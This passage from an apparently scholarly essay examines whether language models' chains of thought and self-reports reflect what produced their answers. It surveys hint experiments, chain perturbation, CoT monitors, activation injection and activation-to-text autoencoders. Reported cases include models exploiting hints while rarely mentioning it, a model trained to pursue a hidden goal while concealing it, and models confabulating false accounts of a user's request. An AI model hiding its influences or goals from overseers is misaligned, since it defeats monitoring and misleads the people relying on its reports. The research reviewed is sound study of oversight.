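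They tested this idea by having models answer each question many times. They reasoned that if a model leaves out the hint only because it is compressing its reasoning, it should mention the hint in some attempts. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, had close to a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Two other small models stayed below 50 per cent. When the researchers put the hint in data tags or marked the suggested answer with black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

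This is weak evidence for their view. If a model mentions the professor at random in 15 per cent of its attempts, it has a 93 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 16. If it mentions the tags in 0.5 per cent of attempts, the chance is only about 8 per cent. So the contrast between the hints might just reflect how rarely the models mention some of them. A user also normally sees only one chain of thought, so it helps them little if another attempt might have been more informative.

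But the distinction is sound. A chain that leaves out the hint may still describe steps that the answer depended on, and the hint experiment doesn't test whether it does.

### Cutting and changing the written steps

Researchers can test whether an answer depended on the written steps by changing the steps and letting the model continue. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, put mistakes into them and reworded them. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied greatly from task to task.

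If we delete the written steps and the answer changes, the text affected the answer, but perhaps not as reasoning, since a model may do worse simply because part of its usual format is missing. We learn more by inserting a mistake. Suppose a model is adding 36 and 59 step by step, and we change its first line to "6 + 9 = 17". If it now answers 97, its answer depends on what is written in the steps.

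An answer that stays the same when the written steps are altered is harder to interpret. The model may have detected the mistake and ignored it, as a good reasoner should. Or it may have been able to answer without any steps, in which case deleting them wouldn't change the answer. Comparing models by how much they depend on their steps is therefore risky. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines such a comparison by Lanham and colleagues, in which a medium-sized model seemed more faithful than both smaller and larger ones. Larger models may depend less on written steps because they can answer more questions without them.

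Zaman and Srivastava applied tests of this kind to chains that had failed the hint experiment. When they replaced the whole chain with three dots, more than 20 per cent of answers changed in many settings, and 60 per cent changed in one. In another test, they retrained a model to "unlearn" one step at a time, then checked whether its answer changed. For one small model, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

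They also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. To do this, they combined the question, with or without the hint, with a chain that the model had written with or without seeing the hint. They used only chains that never mentioned it. The following figures for the chance of the hinted answer are invented:

| | Chain written without the hint | Chain written with the hint |
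| --- | --- | --- |
| **Question without the hint** | 10% | 45% |
| **Question with the hint** | 30% | 70% |

If we add the hint to the question and keep the old chain, the chance rises from 10 to 30 per cent. These 20 points are the hint's *direct effect*. If we instead leave the hint out and swap in the new chain, the chance rises from 10 to 45 per cent, so the *indirect effect* is 35 points. In symbols, let p(q, c) be the chance of the hinted answer given question q and chain c, and let the subscript h mark the versions with the hint:

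direct effect = p(q_h, c) − p(q, c)

indirect effect = p(q, c_h) − p(q, c)

Zaman and Srivastava averaged these differences over many questions. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. So the hint had influenced the answers partly through the chains, even though the chains didn't mention the hint.

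This refutes the idea that such chains only decorate an answer the model had already fixed. But it is less reassuring than Zaman and Srivastava make it sound, because an answer can depend on the written reasoning even if something unmentioned decided which way the reasoning would go. Suppose the juror's horoscope leads him to search his notes for signs of innocence, and he finds some that convince him. His verdict now depends on the evidence he cites, but if the horoscope had told him to be stern, he would have looked for signs of guilt. Similarly, the model may have used the "cosine" of 0.8 to reach its answer, but it had picked that figure to fit the user's suggestion.

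### How much a mention is worth

Readers of a chain of thought usually want to work out from the text whether a hint affected the model's answer. A *likelihood ratio* measures how much the text helps by comparing how often we would see a piece of evidence if a claim were true with how often we would see it if the claim were false.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model mentions a hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint influenced its answer and in 1 per cent of the cases where it didn't. A mention then multiplies the odds that the hint influenced the answer by 25. The model doesn't mention the hint in the other 75 per cent and 99 per cent of these cases, so the lack of a mention multiplies the odds by 75/99, or about 0.76.

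Suppose we first thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the hint mattered (odds of 1 to 4). If the model mentions the hint, the chance rises to about 86 per cent (25 to 4). If it doesn't, the chance falls only to about 16 per cent (0.76 to 4). So a mention can be good evidence that the hint mattered, even from a model that leaves out three quarters of its influences, but the lack of a mention is very weak evidence that it didn't.

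The hint experiment doesn't measure how often models mention hints that had no effect. If a model often writes "the professor says C, but that's wrong" and then answers A, a mention of the professor is poor evidence that the hint affected its answer.

When Mehta instructed the models to look for hints and report them, they mentioned a hint in every one of 1,969 trials. But they also seemed to report one in 68.2 per cent of 220 questions that had no hint, so a report was only about 1.5 times as likely when there was a hint as when there wasn't. Some of these false alarms may not have been real reports, because Mehta searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata", which would also pick up "I see no hints here". The instruction also lowered the models' accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made them follow the misleading hints more often.

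METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports a more encouraging result about chain of thought (CoT). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models difficult mathematical problems with whole-number answers. It chose problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten, then added a clue to the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue, because the right whole number is much harder to guess than the right one of four options.

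Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out. One was a pair of emails containing a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta and a note that the answer to the main problem was the brainteaser's answer plus 4. METR looked at 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out some steps. It found only three in which a model plausibly failed both to mention the clue and to show how it had worked the clue out. METR's standard was looser than Young's, since a model could pass by writing out the clue's arithmetic without saying where the numbers came from. But the result makes sense, because a model that has to write out steps to use a clue will leave those steps in its written reasoning.

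METR then had another language model, which didn't know about the clue, read each problem and chain and decide whether the original model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on the easy clues, which the models often didn't mention. An answer that appears without a proper derivation is suspicious even if the chain doesn't explain where it came from.

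| Evidence, and what it is evidence for | Seen when true | Seen when false | If seen, multiply the odds by | If not seen, multiply by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chain mentions a hint, so the hint mattered (illustrative) | 25% | 1% | 25 | 0.76 |
| METR's judge detects a clue, so the model used one | 99.3% | 3.8% | 26 | 0.007 |
| Mehta's models report a hint as instructed, so there was one | 100% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 0 |

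The first two rows differ mainly in the last column. If METR's judge finds nothing wrong with a chain, that is strong evidence that the model didn't use a clue.

METR made the task easier in some ways. It used a special prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, because they usually ignored them. The runs without clues were on problems that the models could sometimes solve, so the judge may partly have been telling failed attempts from successful ones. A hint that only sways a model between two plausible answers would probably leave less evidence in its chain of thought. Still, METR's result seems to be the best evidence that chains of thought can reveal a process they don't mention, at least when that process takes some work.

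### What training can do to the evidence

These figures could change if developers train models differently. Developers often use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model's settings to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, it doesn't directly reward an accurate account of how the model reached it. Young reports that in Chen and colleagues' study, such training made models mention hints a little more often at first, but this levelled off. When training taught the models to exploit hints for a higher score, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

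Penalising a model for what it says about itself can be worse, because the model may stop mentioning an influence that still affects its answers. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to have a hidden goal. It tried to satisfy the known biases of *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it would add an extra verse about its own poem or put chocolate in a soup. Marks and colleagues also penalised it during training for mentioning these biases, and it then did not reveal them when asked. But Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases active in all 100 short conversations they tried. Suppressing features of this kind reduced the chance of the extra verse from about 48 to about 12 per cent.

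If a penalty cut the illustrative rate of mentions from 25 to 2 per cent where the hint mattered, and left it at 1 per cent elsewhere, a mention would only double the odds that the hint influenced the answer. Silence would multiply those odds by 0.99, leaving them almost unchanged.

An alternative is to reward a model for mentioning what influenced it. Turpin and colleagues tried this in 2025 by training models to report when they were exploiting the scoring. Zaman and Srivastava think it is unclear how far this behavior would generalize, because the tests closely resembled the training. A model might also learn to mention hints whether or not they mattered, which would raise the rate of mentions but make each one weaker evidence of influence. To be useful, the training would have to reward mentions only when the influence was real, and developers can easily check that only for influences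 they have planted.

### Should an explanation describe the cause?

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a model's explanation to describe its workings. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that people who complain that language models can't explain themselves have misunderstood what an explanation is for. When we ask someone "Why did you say that?", we usually want reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer. A model can give such reasons, even though it produces them by predicting more words. Choi says that people also explain what they said without reporting the activity of their neurons, and couldn't report it if they tried.

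Anscombe made a similar point about asking for the grounds of a belief, and the addition example supports it. If we want to know whether 36 and 59 make 95, the schoolbook method is a better explanation than an accurate account of how the model got its answer. Knowing that the answer is near 92 and ends in 5 wouldn't show us why either is true.

But Choi's comparison with people leaves out causal explanations in terms of what the reasoning steps were about. Nobody who asks the superstitious juror about his verdict wants to hear about his neurons. We may still want to know whether the evidence or the horoscope moved him, and he could tell us in ordinary words. A model could similarly have written "you said the answer was 4, so I divided by 5 and got 0.8". That would explain what caused the answer without justifying it or listing activations, and the hint experiment tests for this kind of explanation.

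Whether we need to know what produced a model's answer depends on what we want to do with the answer. Someone who can check the model's justification for himself doesn't need to know, because a good justification gives him reasons to believe the answer, whatever produced it. But suppose a doctor asks a model which of two drugs to prescribe, and she can't check every claim in its reply. If the model would have defended the other drug just as fluently had the patient's letter mentioned that one, she should trust the reply much less. She couldn't discover this by reading the argument more carefully, so she would have to ask again with a different letter.

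The argument from reason also needs the causal kind of explanation. A sound argument that played no part in producing an answer may justify the answer, but it doesn't show that anyone or anything reached it by good reasoning.

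## Can a language model report its own internal states?

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59, perhaps because it could draw only on explanations in its training text. If models can only ever do this, asking them what produced their answers is of little use, even if we could train them to be perfectly honest. Since 2024 several teams have tested whether models can do better, often by changing something inside a model and asking it what has happened.

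### What a report has to depend on

A true report about oneself need not come from introspection. A model may say that it is a neural network because its developers trained it to say so, and it would say so whatever was going on inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for an introspective report. In plain words:

- The report is accurate.
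- It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- The state influences the report inside the network, and not through text the model has already written.
- The model registers that it is in the state before or while reporting it, and doesn't merely turn the state into words.

A model might reread its own output, find that it keeps mentioning the sea, and conclude that it is obsessed with the sea. The third condition excludes this case because anyone else could draw the same conclusion from the same text.

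The fourth condition is harder to apply. Suppose a researcher changes a model's internal state so that it tends to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about" in response to the question, then write "love" only because that is now the most likely next word. The state would have caused an accurate report, but the model may not have recognised anything about itself. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models ever meet this condition.

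### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known early experiment tested only behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues asked models, for example, what the second letter of their continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" would be. A model that would have written "Fuji" should answer "u", without writing "Fuji" first.

In one experiment, Llama 70B was trained on thousands of facts about its own answers, and GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, was trained on the same kind of facts about Llama. If these facts were all that either model could use, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama at least as well as Llama did. But on new sets of questions, Llama's predictions about itself were right 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right only 31.8 per cent of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4 per cent of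 the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6 per cent of the time. Training GPT-4o on more of Llama's answers didn't close the gap, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent.

The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a third model, without telling it about the change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour (35.4 per cent) more often than its old behaviour (21.7 per cent).

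These models seem to have had information about themselves that wasn't in their training examples. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models got it by *self-simulation*, in which a model internally works out what it would write and then finds the second letter. Similarly, a woman can predict what she would order in a restaurant by imagining the menu. She can do this better than a stranger could, even if she doesn't know why she prefers the soup. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a more basic objection to *Looking Inward*, which is that one model may predict itself better than it predicts another because the two differ in their training data or built-in tendencies.

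The advantage also disappeared where it would have been most useful. Models couldn't predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, which had learned from Llama's record, was right 76.5 per cent of the time. Models in the hint experiments often failed to mention this kind of influence on their answers.

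### A word placed in the activations

Lindsey tested reports about internal states more directly, in experiments that Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced that October. A network processes text in a series of stages called layers. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations at one layer after the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers, v, that represents what is distinctive about bread. To inject the concept, he added this pattern to the model's activations, h, while it was reading something else:

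new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection.

Lindsey told the models that he could inject "thoughts" into them, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The wording was the same with and without an injection, so the models couldn't get the answer from the question. At the injection layer and strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time. It reported the thought before mentioning the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

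Lindsey tested two alternative explanations for the model's reports. The first was that the injection just made the model more likely to say yes. He asked it unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the injection produced no more yeses than before. The second was that the model claimed to detect a thought because doing so let it talk about bread. He invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

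So some reports did depend on the states they described, but most trials failed. In one trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Stronger injections made models ramble about the concept or write nonsense. Lindsey also warns that even a successful report may contain invented details that the experiment can't check, such as a claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

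Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how a single answer can combine introspection and invention. He asked a model which word came to mind as it read a sentence, but wrote the answer for it, for example "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. It more often accepted the word as its own if he had injected the pattern for "bread" while it was reading the sentence. Injecting the pattern after the word had no such effect, so the model's answer about its intention seems to have depended on an earlier internal state. But the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

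### Knowing that something is wrong

A language model may detect a disturbance in its internal states without being able to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partly recognised the concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it, but they tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words whatever the researchers had injected.

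Lederman and Mahowald also used stranger control questions than Lindsey's. At many layers, an injected model was just as likely to report that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen answered 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3 per cent of its coherent answers to another question, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it agreed to either of these claims, so a general tendency to answer yes explains only part of the result.

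Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of a network that detect disturbances. In Gemma 3 27B, they found features that normally make the model answer "no". Earlier features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress the "no" features, which allows the model to answer "yes". The model names the concept through largely separate mechanisms in later layers. The naming is less surprising than the detection, since adding a pattern for bread near the end of a network will make "bread" a likely word.

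The default "no" comes from training. Before developers trained Gemma to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. The later training removed the false alarms but apparently also suppressed true reports. When Macar and colleagues removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent.

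| Model | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported one when there was none | Also named the right concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | – | 0 of 100 | about 20% |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 0 of 30 | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 0 of 50 | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| The same, with refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

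The figures for Qwen and Llama are for the best layer in each column and exclude incoherent answers, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. In every row, though, a "yes" is good evidence of an injection. A "no" from the ordinary Gemma is almost no evidence that there wasn't an injection, because the model also answers "no" about nine times out of ten when there was.

### Inside or outside?

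A model might detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is *inside* it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by adding a third kind of trial, called "gaslighting", in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. When the only choice was between an injection and nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also often called the gaslighting an injection. When the choices also included manipulation through the text, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a related experiment on another Qwen model, with the injection confined to the first part of the conversation, and leaves open whether the signal it found would pass this test.

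Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who had labeled sentences about right and wrong actions according to the activations they produced in a model. After seeing some examples, the model could label new sentences the same way, apparently by monitoring its activations. But a simple classifier did as well or better using only the representations of the words before the network processed them. When Singh's team changed the labels so that they no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

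This second result doesn't rule out the possibility that the model based its report on the text on the page. Injection experiments do, and Singh and colleagues accept this, but they object that a model could detect an injection without representing its own states. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activation values exceeded some limit. It would often be right, and the alteration would have caused the report, but few people would say the program was introspecting. I think this objection is compatible with the weaker conclusion that some reports depend on internal states by an internal route, but it removes any reason to infer a general ability to inspect oneself.

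*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) adds a reason to doubt that the task needs much self-inspection. The researchers had a model read nine short sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the disturbed sentence from the model's activations at the point where it answers. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model was right 11.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance. By the end of the model's basic training, the classifier had reached 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent.

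So the model learned to report something that had been easy to read off its activations almost from the start. Even in untrained networks with random settings, a classifier could find a strong disturbance 31.5 per cent of the time. Success also depended heavily on where the disturbance was. Moving it a few layers later in the fully trained model reduced the model's accuracy to 37.7 per cent. Success at finding the disturbed sentence is little evidence that a model could trace a much less conspicuous influence, such as a professor's opinion that had decided its answer.

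### Blaming the user

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found models that missed an interference with their activations and explained it away. Ou asked models for a haiku about one topic, such as a cellphone, while injecting activations that a model produces when it is about to write about another topic, such as a quark. When asked to quote the request, six models gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models whose poems Ou scored, 99 per cent of the haikus were also about the injected topic.

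Warnings hardly helped. Even when the prompt repeated the true topic, the models wrote about that topic alone in only 3 per cent of cases. In one example, the request was for a haiku about a quark and the injected topic was antibiotics. The chain of thought included a false account in which the user first asked for a quark and then corrected the request to antibiotics. In the model Ou examined most closely, stories like this appeared in 46 per cent of chains when the warning named the true topic, and in 8 per cent when it mentioned only that something was wrong. In most of the warned chains, the model just asserted the injected topic without a story.

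This is *confabulation*, a sincere-sounding but false account of why one said or did something. It doesn't quite contradict Lindsey's results, because his models were told that an injection was possible and had to look for one. Ou's models were given an ordinary task, and a different kind of injection changed how they interpreted it. In a sense their reports did depend on their internal state, which was about antibiotics, but the reports were wrong about the request and about where that state had come from. So a report can meet Lindsey's second condition and still mislead readers about why the model wrote what it did.

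### Words learned from other people

Models learn how to talk about themselves from human writing and from their developers' examples. The *provenance objection* is that a self-report may therefore reflect only the training text, not the model's present state. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) argues that a self-report is evidence of the state it describes only if its "I" refers to the model and the report is connected to that state.

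To trace where self-descriptions come from, Šekrst tested two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, at 66 points during their initial training, and OLMo 2 at three later stages. The usual denials of consciousness were almost absent from the text used for initial training, but common in the much smaller set of example conversations that developers chose for later training. The models' self-descriptions also varied with the framing of the question. The finished assistant described a typical human day when Šekrst asked it to write its own diary, but when she asked it to write as a fictional AI, 12 of 25 entries sounded like an AI's. Leaving out the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak changed its self-descriptions more than any rewording did.

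In the diary, "I" seems to refer to an invented person, so the first condition fails. Šekrst also argues that if a model's claim to be conscious is worthless as evidence because training explains it, then a trained denial is worthless too. The effect of removing refusal from Gemma supports a similar point about injections, since training had made "no" the usual answer even when "yes" was true.

A speaker can report her own state in words she learned from other people. A child learns the word "headache" from adults, but she can still use it to report a headache, because she says it when her head hurts and not otherwise. The test for a model's report is likewise whether it changes with the state it describes, and Lindsey's experiment shows that a few do. Šekrst's results show why we shouldn't assume that larger models meet her conditions, but they don't show that larger models never do, because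 her models had between 410 million and 1.4 billion adjustable settings, many times fewer than the models in the injection experiments. The injection results are about reports of planted concepts, so they don't justify believing what a model says about its feelings or motives.

### Reasoning well without knowing it

A model that can't report whether its reasoning was good might still reason well. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes information a system contains, information it uses to decide which conclusions to keep, and information available when it assesses its own reasoning. Rubin's early version of OLMo contained the location of the disturbed sentence but didn't use it to answer. Agolli is interested in systems whose conclusions depend on signs of error that they can't use when assessing their own reasoning.

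In Agolli's example, an AI agent correctly works out from source code that a program has a security flaw. A reviewer with an excellent record finds no particular mistake but warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The agent accepts that its conclusion is probably unjustified but goes on believing it. Philosophers call this *epistemic akrasia*, believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified. It sounds irrational, and a developer might well try to prevent it by making the agent drop every conclusion that its self-assessment rejects.

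An invented example shows how this could make the agent worse. Suppose it considers 100 conclusions, of which 80 are sound. Its self-assessment rejects 15 of the 20 unsound ones and, mistakenly, 10 of the sound ones, so it is right about 85. Suppose also that the process that selects which conclusions to keep responds to some further sign of error, and that of the 25 rejected conclusions it keeps all 10 sound ones and only 2 unsound ones. If we force the agent to follow its self-assessment, it will lose 10 sound conclusions to get rid of 2 unsound ones. The self-assessment is reliable overall, but it is usually wrong when it disagrees with the selection process.

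The self-assessment could be the better guide if the numbers were different, so Agolli recommends comparing what each process can detect that the other misses. Rewarding an agent whenever the two agree isn't safe, because the self-assessment might learn to approve everything. A negative assessment could instead be a reason to check the conclusion again.

This argument is about what is possible, and only experiments can show which existing models are like this. But it is relevant to the argument from reason because it distinguishes responding to good reasons from being able to say that one has done so. Pollock's cyclist, who turns the handlebars the right way without knowing the rule, can do the first but not the second. The quality of a self-report is therefore only weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning behind an answer.

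### Translating activations into English

If we can't rely on what a model says, perhaps we can read its activations instead. In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which turn activations into ordinary sentences. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the procedure:

1. Record a model's activation, h, at one layer.
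2. Give h to a modified copy of the model, called the verbalizer, which writes a short description.
3. Give only the description to a second modified copy, the reconstructor, which tries to recover h.
4. Train both copies to make the recovered activation, ĥ, as close as possible to h.

The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to the mean activation)

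A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. Scores for three Claude models were about 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions contained a good deal of information about the activations.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. Suppose the verbalizer describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the score would be the same even if the claim about softening bad news were missing or false. Similarly, "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas, but only the second suggests how a model got from Dallas to Austin.

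Fraser-Taliente's team deleted individual claims from the descriptions to see how this affected the reconstruction. Deleting true claims about the text did more harm than deleting false ones, though the pattern was noisy. Among false claims, deleting those close to the subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, which fits Šekrst and Geld's view that the score rewards closeness rather than truth. The team didn't test claims about what the model was thinking. Further training didn't reduce the proportion of invented details.

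The descriptions can still be useful as leads. While Claude was writing a couplet, one description suggested it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Autoencoders also helped an auditing agent find the hidden goal that Marks and colleagues had trained into a model.

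In the couplet example, the convincing evidence was that changing the activations changed the word. That check doesn't depend on whether the verbalizer is truthful. Without it, one copy of a model is describing another, and both learned the same habits of description from the same training text, so the provenance objection applies again. Šekrst and Geld point out that checks are hardest to make where we most want them. We can plant a hidden goal in a test model and see whether it appears in the description, but nobody knows in advance what hidden goals, if any, an ordinary model has.

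### Do people know why they believe things?

People confabulate as well. Šekrst and Geld draw on the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked to explain a judgment, they may rely on the situation and on general ideas about what usually causes such a judgment. Lederman and Mahowald compare their models' behavior to this account, since the models seem to detect that something has happened and then make up what it was.

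In an experiment on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, they secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. Many people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and those for real choices. Lindsey's model did something similar when it gave a reason for a word it hadn't chosen.

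These results don't show that people's explanations are always invented. Rebouillat and colleagues (2021) found that people's reports about their choices depended partly on internal evidence of what they had decided, and that misleading feedback had more effect when this evidence was weak. Smith and Miller pointed out in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson's argument compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, which can't show what any one person had access to. Experiments that rerun a single language model avoid this problem.

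K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon tried to say when we can trust such reports. They distinguished reports of what a person is already attending to during a task from explanations of why she did something, which require further inference. Someone adding 36 and 59 gives the first kind if she says aloud that she is carrying the 1, and the second if she tells us a week later why she prefers that method. Fox and colleagues' (2011) review of 94 studies supports the distinction. Simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on people's accuracy on a task, but asking them to describe or explain their thinking was associated with changes in performance.

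A chain of thought is more like thinking aloud than explaining afterwards, because the model writes it while working on the problem. But we can't apply Ericsson and Simon's rule directly, since nobody has shown which activations, if any, correspond to what a person is attending to. Thinking aloud also seems to change a person's reasoning little, whereas a model's written steps become part of its input and can change its answer.

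If a person can reason well without knowing exactly how she did it, we can't conclude that a model isn't reasoning merely because its account of the process is wrong. We still need to check a model's account before we rely on it. We have a lifetime's experience of when to trust other people's reports, and people resemble us in ways that models don't. Developers can also train a model to give almost any description of itself, as the trained denials show. Even with people, we know about choice blindness only because the experimenters had their own record of which face each person had chosen.

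The human evidence also affects arguments that rely on what reasoning feels like. Taliaferro thinks we know from experience that grasping an entailment leads us to a conclusion. For a simple inference, he may well be right that the grasping made the difference, since Tran is attending to his premises about Socrates as he draws the conclusion and can report them as reliably as he can report anything. But when Tran says the premises led him to the conclusion, he is making a claim about causes, and someone explaining why she preferred a photograph she had actually rejected can be just as sure of her explanation.
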